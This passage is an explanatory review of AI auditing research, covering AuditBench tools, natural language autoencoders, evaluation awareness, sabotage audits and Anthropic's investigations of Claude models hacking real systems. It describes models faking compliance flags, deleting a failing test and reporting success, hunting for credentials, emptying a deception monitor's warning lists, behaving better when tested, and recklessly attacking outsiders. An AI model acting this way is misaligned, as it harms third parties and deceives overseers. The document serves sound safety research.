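A run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right. Suppose the agent always makes ten different guesses and a successful list contains one correct guess. At a success rate of 58%, only 5.8% of all guesses are correct, so an agent that had to pick one guess from its list would succeed 5.8% of the time if it picked at random. It would succeed 58% of the time if it always recognized the right one. The published rates don't show where the agent falls between these extremes.

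This scoring favors breadth. The agent is instructed to finish with close to ten guesses if it can support that many, and a tool that returns 100 varied answers gives it plenty to base them on. A tool that points to one topic may gain less from the extra guesses. Some of the planted behaviors, such as flattery and inventing citations, are also flaws that an experienced auditor might suspect in any chatbot. However, the judge rejects vague guesses, which limits how well an agent can score by listing common flaws.

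Ten hypotheses would still be useful to a developer who has time to check each one. But AuditBench has no harmless models, so it can't measure how often the agent would falsely accuse one. This is a serious omission, because the blue team in the sandbagging game readily accused harmless models.

### A test of reading against sampling

AuditBench has no tool for tracing a suspicious answer back through the model's computation to the features that caused it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with attribution graphs. The benchmark therefore compares reading or steering representations with sampling the model's behavior, and doesn't test output-anchored interpretability. Tracing might have helped where the agent saw the behavior but misunderstood it, as with the growing enthusiasm, but somebody would have had to produce an example of the favoritism toward Anthropic before tracing could help with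 it.

The comparison also gives the black-box tools an advantage. An agent that suspects the planted behavior involves AI policy can pass this on as a hint and get up to 100 new samples on that subject. The SAE, activation oracle and logit lens tools accept no input, so the agent can't request the features active in a conversation about a particular law. Steering is more flexible because the agent chooses the prompts. A white-box tool that let the agent choose its prompts might do considerably better, although the agent would have to know when to use it.

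It is also unclear how far any of the results apply to problems that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about auditing games in general, and Sheshadri and colleagues raise it about their own models.

To check their models, the researchers had a language model search 11,060 of the agent's investigations for strange behavior they hadn't planted. In 20.3% of them, the audited model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these cases came from models trained with KTO. The cause was a bug in the training data that put a user's message in place of the assistant's answer in an average of 11.2% of the examples. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers flagged for the problem fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

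They found this unanticipated behavior in the model's outputs and its cause in the training data, without examining any activations. But the behavior was easy to notice, and it was a malfunction rather than a goal.

### Secret words and hidden instructions

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results from white-box tools, although black-box methods still did best. They trained three kinds of models to use a secret while denying that they know it. One gives hints about a secret word, another assumes the user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man), and a third follows a hidden instruction. A language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of a white-box tool.

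On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and SAEs made the auditor more successful in most settings. The same tools gave almost no benefit when applied to the original model, so the useful information came from the secret-keeping model. Lists of words worked better than descriptions of SAE features, which is unsurprising when the secret is a word.

White-box tools helped less when the auditor asked about the secret directly. The model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. Prefilling and having the model write as the user succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the hidden instruction. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it, but combining these techniques with a request for the word in another language helped.

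Plain prefilling worked very well here but brought no gain in AuditBench. The tool-to-agent gap probably explains much of this difference. Cywiński and colleagues tuned the openings on separate examples and ran them for the auditor, while AuditBench's agent had to invent its own. Their auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, which makes an ambiguous clue far easier to interpret. For example, the word "she" in a list is easier to interpret for an auditor who knows that the secret is the user's gender.

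In an earlier draft of the study, white-box methods were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word because the researchers had trained the models that keep a word or a gender secret without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations toward the secret.

### Better tools for the same models

Later work has improved on some of AuditBench's tools. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, rebuilt honesty steering, AuditBench's worst tool. They used 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake and a user asks about it, and trained a classifier to separate the activations of honest and dishonest answers. AuditBench adds the same vector at every token. Their method changes an activation $h$ only if it falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary $m$:

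$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \quad\text{if } \rho < m, \qquad \rho = h\cdot\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the honesty direction, $\rho$ measures how far the activation points along it, and $s$ is a value typical of honest answers. An activation already on the honest side stays unchanged. On AuditBench, this steering doubled the rate of discovering hidden behaviors. The original 22.3% is therefore poor evidence against honesty steering in general, and similar improvements may be possible for other white-box tools.

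*Introspection Adapters* reports that AuditBench's standard agent succeeds 59% of the time when it can use an adapter that makes models describe their own behavior. The agent reached 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. AuditBench's current figure for its best black-box tool is 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller than it appears. Training the adapter also requires several hundred models with known behaviors, all built from the same original model. On the two sandbagging models from the AI Security Institute's game, the adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag, but it didn't describe the two models' specific behaviors correctly.

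Comparing a trained model with its original version has also produced large gains. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a white-box method that takes the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix and keeps only its largest component:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$, ordered from largest to smallest, measure the size of each component, and the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its directions. If narrow training concentrates a behavior in the largest component, dropping the rest should isolate that behavior. The method did substantially better than earlier tools on the document-trained models but barely better than the baseline on the conversation-trained ones.

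The same work describes a black-box method that matches this performance. It compares the two models' scores for possible next words and amplifies the differences, which brings out words that the trained model would almost never produce by itself. If the original model isn't available, the auditor can compare against a model with a safety prompt instead.

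## Reading Claude's internal states before release

Every AuditBench model has a deliberately planted behavior. A developer about to release a new model is looking for problems that nobody planted, and doesn't know whether there are any. Anthropic has done part of this work on its recent Claude models with a method that describes activations in words. The method should suit an auditor who has no hypothesis about what might be wrong.

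### Questions about an activation

AuditBench's activation oracles answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train theirs from a copy of the model they want to study. The prompt has a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to $h$, the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

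$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about a system prompt it can't see. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

All of these activations come from the original model, so a model that learned a secret in further training is a hard test. The oracle still named the secret word in Cywiński and colleagues' models 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the models that follow a hidden instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

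The oracle also makes many wrong guesses. Nobody trained it to express doubt, so it tends to answer even when it has little to go on. Its answers are therefore leads to check, and somebody has to think of the right question first. (A question can be very general, though. Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after narrow training, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. This was typically enough to identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice.)

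### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of at most about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the result:

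$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ is the reconstructor. A description that omits most of the activation's content should produce a poor reconstruction.

In each training step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations from ordinary text, and the reconstructor turns the descriptions back into activations. The researchers adjust the reconstructor's weights to bring its output closer to the original activations. They also use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that led to small reconstruction errors.

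The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

An NLA that always returned the average activation $\bar h$ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the error is 0.5 when always returning the average and 0.15 when using the NLA, the FVE is 0.7.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could develop a code that only they can use. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They train both copies on these summaries before reinforcement learning begins, and later penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far.

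After this warm start, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The writing gets worse during reinforcement learning but stays readable. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

However, the warm start teaches the verbalizer to describe a model's thoughts the way another model imagined them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases. At an FVE of 0.7, the description also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which could include information about a goal.

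### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. For Lindsey and colleagues' couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, it quoted a line about a white jacket that isn't in the couplet.

The researchers had another model pick out the checkable claims in the descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the text. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this test is weak evidence about any single claim. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

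All of this concerns claims about the *text*. If a description states that the model suspects a trick, researchers can't check that against the transcript, but they can test it by editing the description. They have the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and use the difference as a steering vector. In the carrot couplet, Opus 4.6 plans to rhyme with "rabbit". Replacing rabbits with mice in the description stopped it from doing so and often made it end the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time.

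In a second experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to mention a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random steering vector. Unlike the "mouse" edit, this one didn't name the new answer, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. But the behavior is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

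### Russian answers and a rigged calculator

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user got a reply in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

The researchers ran the NLA over the transcript. The descriptions referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and presented the user as really a native Russian speaker. In each of the transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions also mentioned the right language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

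This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of the user's native language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

The investigation started from an output, the readings revealed what the model was representing, and the training data supported the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't imagine what question would have led them to the same observation with a method that requires a question. This is a fair point in favor of NLAs, although an engineer might have thought to search for English prompts with Russian answers anyway. However, they found a mistaken assumption about the user, which is hardly a goal.

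The second case looked more like dishonesty. In automated tests of its behavior, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's result when the result was surprising. In one test, the user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy between its answer and the tool's without planning to deceive anyone. They then traced the answer with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active when the model read the problem, outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

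The search began with an output, moved to representations and returned to the output for confirmation. The graph is good evidence that the model calculated the answer early. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model intended to mislead the user, because a deceptive model could have made the same early calculation.

### Reasoning about a grader

For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, it is less clear whether the search started from outputs or representations. Anthropic used SAE features to screen transcripts from the model's training. *Section 4b*, which summarizes part of the model's system card (the report on its tests), lists features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. This screening starts from representations, but it looks for concepts that somebody has already named.

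In two of the training transcripts in Anthropic's system card, the NLA's verbalizer showed the model's unwritten reasoning about a grader. In the first, the model had to complete a task without macros (small programs that automate steps in a document). It used them anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The variable did nothing. One description of the activations there called it a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

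In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file isn't modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

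Both transcripts contain an act that a careful reader could have found suspicious without looking inside the model. The readings supplied a possible motive. For the deleted test, the SAE partly supported the reading, since a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but no feature for graders was. Anthropic trusts the NLA here because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that its SAE was too small to learn the feature. Anthropic may be right, but the system prompt in this task says that most of the reward comes from passing the tests, so a verbalizer that tends to elaborate on the text could have drawn the theme from there. The rule that repeated claims are more reliable also comes from claims about the text, not about motives. Anthropic didn't test whether the reasoning about a grader influenced what the model did.

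Another experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview shows why such a test matters. The model lacked the credentials it needed to submit a code change, so it searched for them in the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. Weakening the feature made the model solve the task by ordinary means, as one would expect if the feature promoted the search. But strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model then flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Reading a model's features can show that it represents an action as risky without showing whether that representation encourages or restrains the action.

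### The hidden objective without the training data

A more systematic test uses the Haiku model from Anthropic's blind audit, which was trained to seek high scores from reward models. Earlier auditors found this objective mainly through the documents used to train it into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA and a new SAE only on general text that excluded those documents. They gave an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, various combinations of tools and asked it for the root cause of the Haiku model's misbehavior.

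Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12 to 15% of their investigations. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE's features corresponded to single habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea that connects them.

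When the agent succeeded, it typically got the model to show one of its quirks and then applied the NLA across the answer. Some of the resulting descriptions, most often at the token that marks the assistant's turn, identified the quirk as an instance of "known reward model biases". The agent therefore started from an output and read the objective from a representation. It didn't need to elicit a quirk, though, because general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" sometimes led the NLA to name the fictional Oxford study.

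This is the best evidence so far that someone can read a hidden objective from activations without first finding the text that explains it. The evidence is limited because the NLA began as a copy of the Haiku model, so its weights had already been trained on the documents, even though the NLA's own training text didn't include them. An auditor could also start from a copy of the model being audited, but a real model may never have been trained on an explanation of its goal.

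The other is the choice of layer. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the network because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward model biases there. An NLA two-thirds of the way through, where the researchers had put their other NLAs for Claude models, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer might well have picked the wrong layer.

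An NLA still raised agents' success rate when they could search all the training data, but it did not help when they could search only the part with the synthetic documents. In that case, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. They did better with this part than with all the data, apparently because, when they had everything, they expected the problem to come from later training and searched that data first. The NLA did not help them find many more of the model's quirks in any condition.

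### Noticing the test

Audits of this kind assume that the model behaves the same way during a test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model sometimes states this suspicion, but it may also suspect a test without saying so.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion. But one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

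Nobody can check directly whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make the belief more or less likely and looked at whether the readings changed accordingly. For each transcript, they applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from the model's answers and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one description clearly referred to a test.

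First, they compared tests with real use. The readings showed awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations with claude.ai users. It was 4% for Anthropic's own coding sessions, but that was two transcripts out of 50, both about designing evaluations.

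They also steered the model's activations toward "this is a test", which raised the measured awareness on all six tests they tried. Steering the other way lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

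The readings therefore seem to track something real, even when the model states nothing. But the percentages depend on how many tokens are read. If tokens were independent, reading 200 of them instead of 50 would raise the 26% to about 70%. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the readings showed it, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of an answer several thousand tokens long.

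### Does awareness change behavior?

Anthropic tested whether suspecting a test changed how an early version of Mythos Preview behaved by suppressing three internal directions, which represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The model then misbehaved moderately more in automated audits, mainly because it was more willing to help people with harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. For this model, awareness of being tested seems to have made the audit results look somewhat too good, but not to have hidden a very different character.

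Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment using a coding task that tempts the model to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. An auditor who used the version with the extra line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of almost five. The experiment is tentative and covers a single task, but it shows how a purely behavioral audit can go wrong when a model behaves well because it is being tested.

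Awareness has also become more common. In Mythos Preview's audits, 7.6% of turns showed it in some form, mostly unstated, compared with about 0.3% of turns in real coding sessions inside Anthropic. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates significant and noted that the model doesn't always put its awareness into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 and which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, has the highest rate among the recent models that Anthropic compared. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of its audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6%, which counts turns and uses a different method.)

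A score of 6 means an investigator with interpretability tools found readings that connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices would have differed without the awareness. The objection seems right, since readings can suggest such a connection but not its size. Anthropic knows how to measure the size, because it did so in the steering experiment on Mythos Preview.

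*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the AI Security Institute published in December 2026, gives an outside view. In one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than they expected. This strengthens the case for reading activations, but the institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

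### Catching saboteurs that don't hide

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested how much an audit can find without looking inside the model. It used a shorter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. The researchers prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's own work. To make each saboteur, they told a model to do damage, recorded its answers, and trained another copy on those answers without the instruction. They also showed one saboteur documents that gave Claude a motive. They didn't train any of the saboteurs to hide the sabotage.

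An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the five models, based on about 700 scenarios. A human researcher then had two hours to judge the models from the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. In one transcript that exposed a saboteur, the agent asked the model to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for signs of deception. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

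The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations. Even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, so a few acts of sabotage were hard to see in the averages. The human found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores, including the highest scores for bizarre behavior.

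The researchers did not read the models' activations in this audit. They knew that some models might be saboteurs, and they started their search from outputs. The transcripts revealed the goal, in some cases in the model's own words. Taylor, of the AI Security Institute, thinks auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of it, but that present conditions may make this unusually easy.

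One of the saboteurs shows how they could become harder to catch. In a simulated conversation, an employee pressed it to deploy another AI model without authorization, and it refused, as a well-behaved model would. In its private reasoning, which the auditor could read, it mentioned its hidden goal of sabotage and considered that the request might be a test, in which case refusing would earn it trust and more chances later. Treutlein and colleagues haven't tested their audit on a saboteur that leaves such thoughts out of its reasoning, that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, or that only makes errors that could pass for honest mistakes.

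## Investigating misbehavior after it happened

After an incident, investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, whereas the auditors who looked for saboteurs had to find out whether a model had done anything wrong. The investigators already have a record of every step the model took.

In 2026, Anthropic discovered four cases in which Claude models that were supposed to practice hacking on fictional targets had attacked real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines what led the models to do this. The case that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5.

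All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret data on a target machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to access.

### Taking the model at its word

In its first report on three of the incidents, on July 30, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures. Mythos 5 had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes between actions. Anthropic inferred that the model believed this and had attacked real systems by mistake.

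In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. It now sees two problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

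The July and September accounts differ about the model's goal. According to the July account, Mythos 5 was trying to solve the exercise by attacking the exercise's own targets, but mistook real targets for part of the exercise. According to the September account, it was trying to solve the exercise, and the chance of hurting outsiders had little influence on how it did so. A transcript in which the model calls everything a simulation fits both accounts. But they predict different behavior if the evidence changes, because a model that is merely mistaken should stop once it has good reason to think its targets are real.

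### The same evidence, in and out of context

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the preceding context, and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

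This comparison is a little unfair to the model. The copies had to answer the question, while the original could ignore it. The original had also read a prompt that ruled out internet access, which is a legitimate reason to interpret ambiguous evidence differently. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{sim}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{sim})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i\mid \text{real})}{P(e_i\mid \text{sim})}$$

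where $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the outputs. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each output is twice as likely to come from the real internet. After three outputs, a simulation is still about 12 times as likely, and a sensible model would go on calling what it sees simulated. After seven, the real internet is slightly more likely. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. (The outputs aren't independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them. But the model never systematically tested whether it was in one.)

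A model that started out sure it was in a simulation should therefore have become less sure, but Mythos 5 became more sure. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and later stayed close to zero for a long stretch. It rose again to around 30 to 40% after the model's history grew too long and was replaced with a summary. The decline is better evidence of bias than the gap between 79% and 1%, because the prompt can't explain why the model grew more confident as evidence against a simulation accumulated.

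The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was carrying on. It took back the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When the researchers pointed out that it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

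### Editing the transcript

Resampling relies on what a model does rather than what it says when questioned. Researchers pick a point in the transcript, change something the model has just read, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it still takes the action in question. If one change makes the model stop and another doesn't, this shows which considerations its behavior depends on.

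Just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, the researchers added clues that it was on the real internet, such as genuine-looking certificate information. The share of continuations in which the model mentioned that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted on the plan in about 45% of them. Clues that the environment was fake made no clear difference to its actions either. These results are hard to reconcile with the July account, in which believing it was in a simulation allowed the model to attack.

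But some information did change the model's behavior. When a tool output included an explicit statement that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. When the last thing in its context was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

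This effect complicates interviewing a model, because a question is always the last thing in its context, where a reminder had the most influence. The model may therefore give a careful answer that is sincere, insofar as a model can be sincere, and still act differently a few turns later.

Resampling has two weaknesses. The edited transcript still contains everything harmful the model did before the edit, so some of the model's later behavior may just continue that pattern. In longer continuations, another Claude model makes up the tool outputs, which may not match what a real system would return. Comparisons between edits are more trustworthy than any single rate because both problems affect all conditions.

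### Similar attacks, different reasons

Resampling also shows that the models in these incidents attacked for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning described the company as real, and when asked, it said so 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also said it had authorization. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the rate at which the model acted against the company barely changed, from 69% to 67%. A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless, such as reading public pages. A note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero.

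Opus 4.7's behavior therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission. This was still reckless, because the model almost never considered who had given that permission. When the researchers asked, it admitted every time that nobody had.

An internal research model appeared to behave better. It spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a replica, and attacked an outside system. Then it recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its original decision to stop is weaker evidence of good intentions than it would have seemed in July. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances aren't independent, it might never stop. Anthropic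 doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

When the same model was told that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that the model had been under pressure to finish something and had no accepted way to leave it unfinished. A single transcript that ended well could not have revealed this.

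### What the activations added

Up to this point the researchers had worked entirely with text and actions. They then looked at Mythos 5's activations with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and with a simpler tool called the template lens, or T-lens. To build the lens, they take a large collection of text and average the activations that come just before a given word $w$:

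$$\mu_w=\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{n=1}^{N_w}h_n$$

Here $N_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs. The next step is to measure how closely a new activation $h$ resembles $\mu_w$. If $h$ resembles the activations that usually precede "perhaps", the model may be representing doubt, even if it writes a different word next.

Both tools gave hints of doubt that the model didn't express. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored slightly higher than usual on 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text explicitly called it simulated. Repeated descriptions of rationalizing, such as "building a justification for continuing", accompanied 4% of the answers in which the model insisted that it was harming nobody.

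Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive. NLA descriptions can contain fabrications, and a list of single words is hard to interpret. The descriptions of rationalizing could also be accurate even if the model believed it was in a simulation, because a model that argues this and then carries on is building a justification for continuing either way. The word "real" is ambiguous too. One description called a payment page real, which could mean that the page belonged to an actual company or just that it had loaded properly. The T-lens figure has a control but the 44 actions don't, so it is unclear how often an NLA would describe an environment as real if the model had no doubts.

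The researchers did make such a comparison for the internal research model. They found signs of rationalization in 10 of 210 answers in which the model promised not to attack real targets and then carried on, and no reliable signs in answers where it acknowledged the truth and stopped. But the model can have acknowledged the truth and stopped in at most 15 answers to that question. Even if rationalization were equally common in both groups, fewer than one of those 15 would be expected to show it.

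The researchers started from the model's actions and used activation readings late in the investigation, to test a suspicion they already had. The edited transcripts did the most to change their view of the model's motives. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more than resampling or activation readings, because researchers have the most experience with reasoning and answers. This is a little surprising, since the July account took one version of what the model said at face value. The September assessment instead compares what the model says under different conditions.

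### No single cause and no warning

The researchers also searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning. They found milder versions, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. If training had rewarded the habit, it should have become more common. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, and in some of those tasks a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model really was in a simulation during these tasks, so training may have taught it to assume one whenever it was uncertain.

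A decision about training probably contributed too. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle. The company worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

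That plausibly contributed, but it doesn't explain where the tendency came from. Anthropic found no single root cause and doesn't fully understand why the problem was so severe in this model.

Before the release, auditors had not found misalignment this serious. They had earlier seen related behavior in other Claude models, such as Mythos Preview's search for credentials. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. Even if the auditors had suspected recklessness, they could have missed this behavior, because they would also have had to guess the situation that triggers it.

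### A second incident, at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident in July 2026, when it had deliberately given the models internet access, as was its practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute wasn't yet sure to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

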